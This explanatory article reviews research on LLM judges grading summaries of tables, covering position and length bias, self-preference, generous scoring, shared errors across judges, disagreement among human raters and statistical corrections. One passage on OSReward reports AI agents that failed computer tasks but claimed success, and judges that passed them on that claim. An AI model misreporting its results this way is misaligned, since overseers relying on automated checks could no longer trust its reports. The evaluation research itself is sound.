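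A reference answer doesn't help a judge check claims it doesn't cover. Suppose a model writes that South stayed the largest region although its sales fell 15%. S1 neither supports nor contradicts the 15% figure or the correct figure of 5%, so a judge with only S1 has no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. A judge with the table only has to compare South's sales of 200 and 190.

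## How LLM judges grade summaries and where they err

The case for leaving summarisation out of benchmarks is partly right that only LLM grading remains, and that it is subjective and fuzzy. Other automatic methods exist, but those that researchers have tried on table summaries agree with people even less than LLM judges do. LLM grading is also fuzzy, because of vague questions, random variation and bias. Errors that many judges share are the hardest to remove.

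### From a prompt to a score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in categories such as writing, reasoning and maths. Most have no stored answer, so Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade chatbots' replies and compared its verdicts with people's.

To grade S1, S2 and S3, the three summaries of the sales table, we give the judge a prompt that contains the table, one or more of the summaries and an instruction. The instruction should state the criteria, but some researchers leave them out. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked their judges only to name the best summary. The judges in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. For the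 sales table, we could replace informativeness with usefulness to the head of the South region.

We also have to choose the form of the verdict. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two summaries and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single grading, it scores one summary at a time. Zheng and colleagues' third form adds a reference to the prompt. Pairwise comparison reveals small differences better, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. The 26 models on the MMTU leaderboard would form 325 pairs for each table, or 650 verdicts if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Single grading needs only 26 verdicts per table, but the scores may shift when a newer model replaces the judge.

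Next, a program extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. Fang and colleagues told their judges to output only a name, but some judges quoted their chosen summary instead, so the researchers had to recover those verdicts by matching text. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, up to 3.8% of replies had the wrong format. If the program counts an unreadable reply as a fail, the model under test loses marks for the judge's mistake. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about early reading, sensibly gives multiple-choice answers that its program can't read to an LLM judge or leaves them out of the calculation. Its results record which method produced each verdict.

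The last step is to average the verdicts over tables, runs or judges. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, takes the median score of three judges from different developers. If they give an essay 7, 7 and 2, the median is 7 and the mean is 5.3, so one unusually harsh judge has little influence on the median. *GPBam* also gives the judges three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If the last two score well, something is wrong with the judges. A table benchmark could use false summaries like S3 in the same way.

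### The agreement figure from 2023

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared pairs of replies. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

These figures leave out ties and pairs where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the replies swapped places, which together made up just over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a human. With everything included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (63%). Neither rate is very high, and random verdicts would agree 33% of the time.

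Norman and colleagues tested 21 newer judges on the same votes and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it, because 85% agreement with a chance level of one third would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% excludes. Zheng and colleagues' 66%, which includes ties, gives a kappa of 0.49 at the same chance level.

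Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the models being compared, from about 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The overall figure is therefore too optimistic for close comparisons, the cases leaderboard builders mostly care about.

Some of the disagreements may not have been errors. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

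### Vague questions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested whether more detailed prompts bring LLM judges' ratings closer to human ratings. The prompts ranged from one that gave only the task and the scale to one that also defined the levels of the scale and included worked examples. Ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity, and their ratings were compared with the average of 10 to 15 human ratings per sentence.

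The longer prompt made almost no difference for sentiment. For toxicity, where the human raters agreed less with each other, it reduced the judges' average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Defining the criterion seems to help most when people would otherwise interpret it differently, as they do when judging which summary is "better".

A rating scale can be similarly vague. When the judges rated toxicity from −3 to 3, their scores were 0.31 points too high on average, probably because zero looks like the natural score for a neutral sentence, even though −3 meant the least toxic. More detailed prompts reduced this effect.

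Another option is to have the judge classify errors instead of giving a number. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), some judges only chose an error category, which a fixed table converted into a score. With ordinary five-point ratings, the systematic errors of two judges worked against the human preference in 29 and 21 of 48 comparisons. With categories, this happened in four comparisons for each judge. For the sales table, the categories might be a wrong figure, a wrong region and an unsupported cause. The judge would still have to recognise the error, but everyone could see how many points were deducted for it.

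### Generous scores and ties

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, studied judges that score one response at a time without a reference. They had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts on a five-point and a ten-point scale. Each prompt had two responses, one better than the other according to GPT-4.

The scores bunched near the top. On the ten-point scale, the better responses often averaged above 8, but two of the strongest judges gave even the worse responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues' explanation is that most responses look good in isolation. The result was a large number of ties:

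| Judge | Scale | Better response scored higher | Tie | Worse response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The finer scale helped Llama, whose correct verdicts rose by 11 percentage points and wrong ones by only 4. InternLM's correct verdicts rose by about 17 points and its wrong ones by 18, which is no better than breaking its ties at random, so a finer scale helps only if the judge can make finer distinctions.

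LLM judges' scores bunch together partly because the criterion doesn't define the difference between a 7 and an 8, and partly because of a systematic bias. A bias that adds one point to every summary's score doesn't change the ranking. Ties are a bigger problem because they hide real differences between summaries.

Girrbach and colleagues' remedy uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score k before it writes one:

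score = the sum of k × p(k)

Suppose the judge gives S1 an 8 with probability 60% and a 9 with probability 40%, and gives S2 an 8 with probability 70% and a 7 with probability 30%. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 8.4 and 7.7. Across several benchmarks, using these averages raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points over ordinary ten-point ratings with ties broken at random. The main drawback is that most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't reveal these probabilities.

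A pass/fail judge can err by passing a wrong output (a false accept) or failing a right one (a false reject). A judge that is too generous makes false accepts. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) ran experiments in three languages and found that judges without a reference tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. The changes generally agreed with a sample of human annotations, so most were probably corrections.

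One cause of grading errors is that the judge can't answer the question correctly itself. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that, without a reference answer, judges agreed well with financial experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly.

Judges also err by accepting an output's claims without checking them. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. False accepts outnumbered false rejects by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The verdicts depended far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so a failed attempt that ended with a claim of success often passed. A summary that confidently states a wrong figure could pass in the same way if the judge doesn't check it against the table.

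When a judge accepts incorrect summaries, models look more alike. If it passes every correct summary and 40% of the incorrect ones, a model with 90% correct summaries scores 94% and a model with 70% scores 82%. If the weaker model's errors are more persuasive and the judge passes 80% of them, both models score 94%.

LLM judges can also be too harsh. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for errors in summaries without seeing the articles, and it flagged most of the correct sentences. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that three LLM judges gave lower scores than people on six of seven sets of rated texts. In one set, which contained essays by language learners, people gave one of the top two levels 36% of the time, while no LLM judge did so more than 4.2% of the time.

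Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that a judge's strictness depends on its prompt. When their judges checked answers against a known solution, the most detailed prompts cut the share of errors that were false accepts by 28.9 percentage points, with little effect on overall accuracy. That amounts to roughly six answers per judge, because the judges were 96.5% accurate on 600 answers and so made about 21 errors each. Still, a benchmark's builders can't assume they know whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, and have to measure it for the prompt and model they are using.

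### Different verdicts on reruns

Girrbach and colleagues also measured random variation by having each judge rate every response ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Norman and colleagues review earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but sometimes only 70% of the time at 1. Girrbach and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7.

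Setting the temperature to 0 is a common remedy for scores that vary between runs, but it hides the judge's uncertainty without reducing it. If a judge is almost evenly split between an 8 and a 9 but slightly favors the 8, it will give an 8 every time, and the summary will get the same score as one that is clearly an 8. Averaging several runs at a higher temperature would give about 8.5, which is more informative but takes more compute.

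Some models don't let users set the temperature. Rao and Callison-Burch had to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at a temperature of 1, and when they spot-checked 82 items by running each twice, it gave the same verdict both times on 71. This much variation is manageable in a benchmark with thousands of questions, as long as the reported margin of error includes it.

### Order

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of two replies affects the verdict. They used the same model to generate two similar replies to each question, then showed them to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever reply came first. The test was hard because even a person might have struggled to tell some of the replies apart.

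The cause of this position bias isn't clear. Zheng and colleagues suspected either the training data or the fact that these models process text from left to right, but tested neither explanation. Fang and colleagues found that the preferred position also varies by model size. Smaller models tend to prefer the first summary and larger ones the last.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias as how far one position's share of wins was from one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose the same position about 69% of the time. Recent and expensive models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083.

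When an LLM judge compares two summaries, the order in which they appear systematically biases its verdict. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judge calls and turns inconsistent verdicts into ties. For a large benchmark, choosing the order at random for each pair requires only one call per pair and keeps the bias from favouring either model on average. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of judges for a dental hygiene coach, avoids the problem by scoring each response in its own prompt, although scores given this way are more likely to cluster together.

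### Length

Zheng and colleagues padded 23 replies that contained a numbered list by putting a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

Length bias seems to have become much smaller. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length for all 21 judges they studied. They used only one prompt, on chatbot replies, and warn that other prompts could give different results.

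Length is harder to separate from quality in a summary. A longer summary of the sales table would usually report more facts, so a judge asked to reward informativeness should often prefer it. Zhang and colleagues' human judges also tended to choose longer summaries. If the task doesn't specify a length, a preference for longer summaries is partly the result of a vague criterion. Fang and colleagues avoided this by using only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and telling the models to write about 100. A benchmark can do the same by stating a word limit and enforcing it with a script.

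### Familiar text

A judge may also favour its own text. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's replies won about 10% more often with GPT-4 as the judge than with human judges, and that Claude-v1's won about 25% more often with Claude-v1 as the judge. But GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own replies, and the study had too little data to be sure the effect was real.

Later research, which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reviews, confirmed that judges recognise and favour their own text. It also linked this preference to the judge's familiarity with the text, as well as to the model family that wrote it. LLMs write in fairly similar ways, so a judge could favour other models' summaries over human ones for the same reason.

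Fang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They had nine judges, with between 1 billion and about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compare human and machine summaries of 562 articles. The judges saw each pair in both orders and made more than 94,000 judgements. They rarely chose the human summary. Eight of the nine judges chose the machine summary more often when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one, measured by the average of ROUGE and BLEU scores. The order of the summaries affected the judges' choices more when the two were more alike.

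Part of this pattern is almost inevitable, because a judge can't consistently prefer one of two nearly identical summaries. Even a fixed preference for machine text would show only when the summaries differed. The study is good evidence that small judges prefer machine summaries, but it's hard to tell how much of that preference is bias. It had no human ratings of which summary was better, the prompt didn't define "best", and some of the human summaries may have been worse.

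The usual remedies for a judge's preference for its own text are to leave out its verdicts on that text and to use judges from other developers. Neither removes a general preference for machine-written text. A benchmark needs some human verdicts to detect that preference.

### Wrong sums

S3 incorrectly states that South grew by 50%. A judge can detect the error only by calculating the growth rate, and it may skip that step if the sentence sounds right.

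Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including some where it could solve the problem when asked separately. The answers in the prompt seem to have misled it. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, although it often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate prompt and was then shown that solution as a reference.

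These errors are best thought of as a systematic bias towards accepting what the output states, since the sum has one right answer and the judge may get it wrong every time.

Ten questions are very few, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Judges have improved a lot. Norman and colleagues tested them on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the correct answer to problems in subjects such as maths and coding. GPT-4o was right 67% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 96% of the time, even though the researchers had switched off extended reasoning in models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A current judge would very probably catch the error in S3, but for long tables with many figures, checking the claims with code is safer.

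### A test on tables

*FreshTab* is the most direct evidence on how well judges grade statements about tables. Its builders, at Charles University in Prague, wanted tables that models couldn't have memorised, so they collected ones from Wikipedia pages that were new between February and May 2025. They compared three sets:

- an older benchmark called LoTNLG, in which most of the tables are about sport
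- 100 new tables with the same mix of subjects
- 200 new tables, divided equally between sport, politics, culture and other subjects

LLMs wrote one-sentence insights about the tables. For 50 tables from each set, crowd workers read the insights from four of the models and highlighted any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. The builders then compared these annotations with the judgments of three automatic graders. Two, TAPAS and TAPEX, are models trained to decide whether a table supports a statement. The third was an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, given a prompt that closely followed the crowd workers' instructions.

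TAPAS had a correlation of only 0.12 with the crowd workers' judgments and TAPEX 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the LLM judge. A trained checker's results should be easier to repeat than an LLM judge's, but this is of little use if they barely correlate with whether people find errors.

The choice of grader also changed the conclusion. TAPEX gave most of the models lower scores on the new tables than on the old ones, even when the mix of subjects was the same, but crowd workers found fewer errors on the new tables. Someone who relied on TAPEX would have concluded that models do worse on tables they haven't seen before, when the lower scores may have come from TAPEX's own errors. The LLM judge's scores showed few significant differences between the old and new tables, which was closer to the human result. The more varied set was harder under all three kinds of evaluation.

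A correlation of 0.53 is still modest, as it means the judge's scores account for about 28% of the variation in the human ones (0.53 squared). Crowd workers make mistakes too, so even a perfect judge wouldn't reach 1. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, is also dated. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that it chose correctly only 66% of the time, about 30 percentage points less than the best judges. A current model would probably agree with the crowd workers better. *FreshTab* found no sign that Llama favoured its own insights, which were among those the crowd workers checked from four models.

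The models made fewer errors on the new tables partly because they often wrote simpler statements, such as which qualifying group France was in. On the old tables, they wrote insights that required counting, such as how many episodes had ratings above 16%. Gemma wrote the most simple statements and got higher scores from the LLM judge. A judge that only checks for errors favors summaries that contain little information, so *FreshTab*'s results are evidence about faithfulness but not salience.

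### Why adding judges has limits

*GPBam* and *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* each combine three judges from different developers. This helps more when the judges make different mistakes.

Suppose nine judges each misjudge 20% of summaries. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if half of each judge's errors are on summaries that all nine misjudge, the vote is wrong at least 10% of the time, and adding judges won't help.

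Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges share many errors. They collected 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks with human labels, covering texts such as essays, dialogues and chemistry answers. They gave these to LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and to Jev, a decision model that gives only probabilities. On each of the seven sets that used graded levels, they picked the 12 errors that Jev made with the most confidence.

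The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected rate for independent errors was 50.3%, allowing for the judges' general tendency to score too low. On all seven sets, the judges also agreed with each other more than with the human labels. When Rao and Callison-Burch took the median of the judges' verdicts, it was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

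The 96% probably overstates the problem. It covers only the most confident errors, and the excess over the baseline was smaller across all of Jev's errors. Of the 72 confident errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on items where the human raters were split, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable verdicts that differed from the label. The judges may also have lacked rating conventions that the human raters knew. Even so, the results on the other items suggest that judges from different companies aren't close to independent.

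*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) shows that a panel of judges can be better overall than its members and still fail on a particular kind of question. A panel of five judges graded answers from two models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.96 for one model and 0.90 for the other, while single judges scored 0.90 to 0.94 and 0.82 to 0.87. But the panel also rejected 11 and 10 of 12 answers about former states, a known weakness of the single judges. A more lenient cut-off reduced the rejections to 2 and 4, so how a panel combines its verdicts can matter as much as which judges are on it.

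A table benchmark could face the same risk. For example, every judge might accept a plausible explanation for East's growth that the table doesn't support, and their agreement would then look like evidence that the explanation was right.

### Judges that agreed with people

The strongest evidence in favour of LLM judges comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. It compared human and machine summaries on five datasets of news, science, law and other long material. Three crowd workers rated and ranked each set of six summaries, one by a person and five by models, without knowing who had written them. The five models then served as judges, using the same four criteria as the workers.

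To limit self-preference, the researchers left out each model's ranking of its own summary and averaged the rankings of the other four judges. Human summaries ranked above the models' summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset. The crowd workers also preferred the human summaries, in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Both the judges and the crowd workers scored the human summaries higher on content, but not always on coherence.

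Excluding a judge's verdict on its own summary doesn't stop the judge from favouring other models' summaries over human ones. The human summaries won despite any such bias.

This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, whose judges rarely chose a human summary. The judges in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* were far more capable, and they were given defined criteria instead of just the word "best". The human summaries also came from different datasets and may have been better. We can't tell which difference mattered most without a study that changes one at a time, but the results show that LLM judges don't always prefer machine text.

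The agreement between judges and crowd workers is also between averages over many documents. It is good evidence that a carefully designed panel can rank the writers of summaries in roughly the same order as people would, but much weaker evidence about any single verdict. A panel could match the crowd workers' win rates while disagreeing with them about many individual summaries.

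## Checking a judge when human raters disagree

Researchers usually test an LLM judge against human ratings. They collect several ratings of each output, combine them into a single gold label, often by majority vote, and count how often the judge's rating matches it. This method assumes that every output has one correct rating.

The assumption can hold even if the task has many correct outputs. Hundreds of different summaries of the sales table are true, but the question "Is S3 true?" has one right answer, so a gold label makes sense. The answer is no, because S3 lists South's growth as 50% when South's sales fell. The question "Is S1 a good summary?" may not have one right answer, since a finance director could think S1 is good and the head of the South region could disagree without either being wrong. A judge can therefore be checked when a task has many correct summaries, but checking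 is harder when the rating has no single right answer either.

### Rater error and indeterminate ratings

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating indeterminate if more than one answer to the rating question is reasonable. Their model of human ratings gives three reasons why two people might rate the same output differently:

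- They interpret the output or the criterion differently.
- One of them makes a mistake, perhaps through a lapse in attention.
- Both find several answers reasonable, but they have to choose one and choose differently.

Disagreement counts as rater error only when it comes from a mistake, such as passing S3 after mixing up South and East. A rater who made that mistake would change their verdict after another look at the table, but one who prefers S2 to S1 because they care about South would keep that preference. Guerdan and colleagues make much the same distinction by asking which answers a rater would consistently endorse when doing the task carefully.

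A majority vote removes many of the raters' independent mistakes, as it does with a panel of LLM judges, but it helps much less when raters have a real difference of opinion. If 60% of all possible raters prefer S1 to S2, a panel of five will vote for S1 about 68% of the time. A panel of 500 would almost always vote for S1, and a judge that picked S2 would then be scored as wrong against the gold label, even though the people who prefer S2 aren't mistaken.

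### What a forced choice hides

Most rating tasks use a forced choice, in which the rater has to pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with a response set, which contains every answer the rater finds reasonable. In an invented example, ten people rate S1 and S2 on the question "Does this summary report what matters?"

| Summary | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice (yes–no) |
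|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6–4 |
| S2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6–4 |

The forced choice gives the same result for both summaries, although raters' opinions of them differ greatly. Nobody objects to a "yes" for S1, while four people reject it for S2. With two answers there are three possible response sets, so the forced choice reduces three numbers, one for each response set, to two. Guerdan and colleagues show that whenever a task has more response sets than answers, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same forced-choice result.

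Scoring judges against the majority vote can make the better judge look worse. Suppose judge A marks both answers for S1 and picks "no" when it must choose one, while judge B marks only "yes". Both mark only "yes" for S2. The majority vote is "yes" for both summaries, so B matches both gold labels and A matches one. But for S1, eight of the ten raters marked the same answers as A, and two marked the same as B.

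Guerdan and colleagues' preferred measure detects this. For each answer, it squares the difference between the share of raters who marked it and the share of the judge's runs that marked it, then adds the squares. For S1, all the raters marked "yes" and 80% marked "no", so A's error is 0² + 0.2² = 0.04 and B's is 0² + 0.8² = 0.64. Both judges have an error of 0.32 on S2. On average, A's error is 0.18 and B's is 0.48, so A matches the raters better.

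In the first version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial LLMs to rate the toxicity of online comments. Using the usual check, they selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected by accounting for rating indeterminacy. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, and the judge selected by the usual check performed up to 31% worse.

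One of the tasks was rating the fluency of news summaries. In a draft of the study with eight judges, the researchers estimated how often a judge that had to choose one answer and chose "no" would also have accepted "yes". The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so a forced "no" can mean quite different things depending on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best judge of fluency by one measure of agreement, but using it instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

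There are two reasons to treat these percentages with caution. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to try a range of assumptions, based on what the judges did, about how people would have filled in response sets. They also defined good performance in terms of response sets, which favours a check that uses them. The 31% is best read as how bad the usual check can get, and the loss will often be smaller.

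The remedies take fairly little work. The simplest one is to add an answer such as "both are reasonable", so that nobody has to choose arbitrarily. If a benchmark's builders already have forced choices, they can collect response sets for a small part of the data. In the draft study, 100 items with both kinds of rating worked almost as well as full information. Where only forced choices exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge with the full distribution of human ratings instead of the majority vote. Response sets take raters more effort, and the method works only for a fixed list of answers, so it can't be used for a score from 1 to 100.

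### How far people agree about summaries

SummEval (2021) is one of the few public datasets of summaries that include several ratings of each summary and a record of who gave them. It has 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (faithfulness to the article), fluency and relevance.

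Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, rate the same summaries. Some raters are simply stricter than others, and Cong and colleagues wanted to remove this from the comparison. They used a statistical model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model. For each step up the five-point scale, it sets

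log odds of the higher rating = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − strictness of the criterion − difficulty of the step

Fitting the model separately to the human ratings and the LLM ratings gave two estimates of each summary's quality. The correlation between these estimates was 0.37.

That figure depends heavily on which people the judges are compared with. For the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.41 with all eight raters and 0.69 with the three experts alone. The judges were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of raters. A benchmark builder would have thought these judges rather poor after checking them against the full panel, but fairly good after checking them against the experts. The figures don't show whether the crowd workers made more mistakes or interpreted the criteria differently.

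Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion were from what the Rasch model predicted. A large gap means the raters diverged in a way that strictness can't explain. If the same cases were hard for people and LLMs, their gaps would be large in the same places, but the correlation was only 0.15. Some of that weakness is probably noise, since a gap based on eight human ratings is a rough measure. But the two groups also differed systematically by criterion. A rating counted as hard if its gap was above the group's median. By that measure, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the LLMs and 51% for people, while 35% of the coherence ratings were hard for the LLMs and 57% for people.

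These results suggest that, at least for small judges and news articles, disagreement within a panel of LLM judges doesn't show which summaries people disagree on, so a benchmark's builders can't rely on it to find indeterminate cases without paying human raters. Cong and colleagues had modest success using simple features of the text to predict which cases are easy for people but hard for LLMs. For consistency, the number of digits was among the most useful features, which is relevant to tables because they often contain many numbers.

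### Labels for whole summaries and for their sentences

Raters may not apply even the consistency criterion as the benchmark's builders intend, though it looks like the safest one for a gold label because a claim is either in the source or it isn't. For example, a summary of the sales table might read, "Sales rose 12% to 560. East grew fastest, by 50%. South's sales rose 5%." The last sentence is false, so the whole summary is unfaithful under the strict rule that most faithfulness benchmarks assume. A rater who forms an overall impression may well pass it because two of its three sentences are right.

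Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether raters do this. Their four benchmarks have only one human label per summary, so they had five open LLMs judge each sentence separately. They then took both the minimum and the mean of each summary's verdicts. The minimum follows the strict rule and is 0 if any sentence fails. The mean gives partial credit, which is 0.67 in the example above.

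The human labels correlated with the mean at least as well as with the minimum in most of the tests. They correlated more strongly with the mean for all five LLMs on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. The differences were often small. With the largest LLM, the gap was widest on one benchmark, where the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum, and narrowest on another, where they were 0.41 and 0.40.

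One wrong LLM verdict can turn the minimum from 1 to 0 but changes the mean much less, so the LLMs' errors could favour the mean. Zhang, Feng and Zhou worked out how accurate the sentence verdicts need to be for a sound comparison, then checked 492 sentences by hand and found that all five LLMs were accurate enough.

The more direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five LLMs flagged the same sentence or sentences as unfaithful. A human annotator reviewed up to 25 of these summaries from each benchmark and agreed that 61 of the 78 sentences every LLM had flagged were unfaithful. Some of the errors were leftover website text, such as navigation links, which a rater might reasonably have ignored. Others were invented facts or wrong names.

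These are mostly rater errors, and a majority vote won't necessarily remove them, because several raters can form the same favourable impression. If the gold label passes the three-sentence summary and the judge correctly fails it, the comparison records a false reject. Some of the disagreement may also come from the instructions, since "Is this summary faithful?" doesn't specify whether one small error is enough to fail a summary.

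### Checks that need no human labels

One way to check a judge without human raters is to test whether its verdicts are consistent with each other. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, took 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 LLMs compare every pair of answers in both orders. They counted how often the verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and how many verdicts would have to change for the six answers to form a consistent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers S1 to S2, S2 to S3 and S3 to S1, no ranking fits all three verdicts.

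Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, and people were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks. Across the 13 models, consistency scores correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9 with results on benchmarks that have answer keys, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily right, since one that always prefers the false summary would get a perfect consistency score.

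Another way to check a judge is to borrow reliability statistics from educational testing, but Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that these can easily mislead. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Zhu chose which claims each answer included, so the correct verdicts were known without human ratings. Zhu usually replaced a missing claim with a decoy, a sentence on the same topic that stated something else. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present, and gave a full set of readable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

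Zhu calculated KR-20, a common coefficient that has a maximum of 1 and can be calculated without the correct answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. Someone who took 0.5223 for the judge's reliability would probably reject the judge, even though verdicts with no errors score almost the same.

The explanation is that KR-20 measures how strongly the items on a checklist go together, that is, whether an answer that contains one claim tends to contain the others. With K items and an average correlation of c between them, it is roughly

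K × c / (1 + (K − 1) × c)

The average correlation between Zhu's claims was 0.098, which gives a KR-20 of 0.52 for ten claims. Zhu had chosen the claims for each answer largely at random, so they would correlate only weakly whoever graded them. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

The match to two decimals is partly luck. Independent errors by the judge would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised the coefficient again. KR-20 is therefore even less useful for checking a judge, because clustered errors can make a judge look more reliable than independent errors would.

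### From error rates to a corrected score

The rates at which a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects claims do describe the judge, and measuring them requires correct verdicts to compare with. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so almost all its errors were false accepts. Just five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five could fix a good part of the problem.

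These two rates determine how far the judge's score will be from the truth. If t is the true share of correct items, a the false accept rate and r the false reject rate, then

judge's score = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

Zhu's answers contained 5.45 of their ten claims on average, so t is 0.545. The formula gives 0.545 × 0.999 + 0.455 × 0.104 = 0.592. A grader who knows the error rates can run the calculation backwards:

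t = (judge's score − a) / (1 − a − r)

This gives (0.592 − 0.104) / 0.895 = 0.545, as it should. The correction is uncertain because nobody knows the error rates exactly. Zhu's 95% interval for the false accept rate runs from 5.5% to 15.5%. With the same score of 0.592, the lower end gives a corrected score of 0.57 and the upper end gives 0.52.

Even a benchmark that needs only a ranking has to allow for error rates that differ between models. Suppose the judge never rejects a correct summary, and that model B's mistakes are more persuasive than model A's:

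| Model | True share correct | False accept rate | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.640 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.685 |

The judge ranks B above A, although A is better. Correcting both scores with an average false accept rate of 0.20 gives 0.55 for A and 0.61 for B, which is still the wrong order. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides them by the same number, so it can't change their order. The benchmark's builders have to measure the false accept rate separately for each model.

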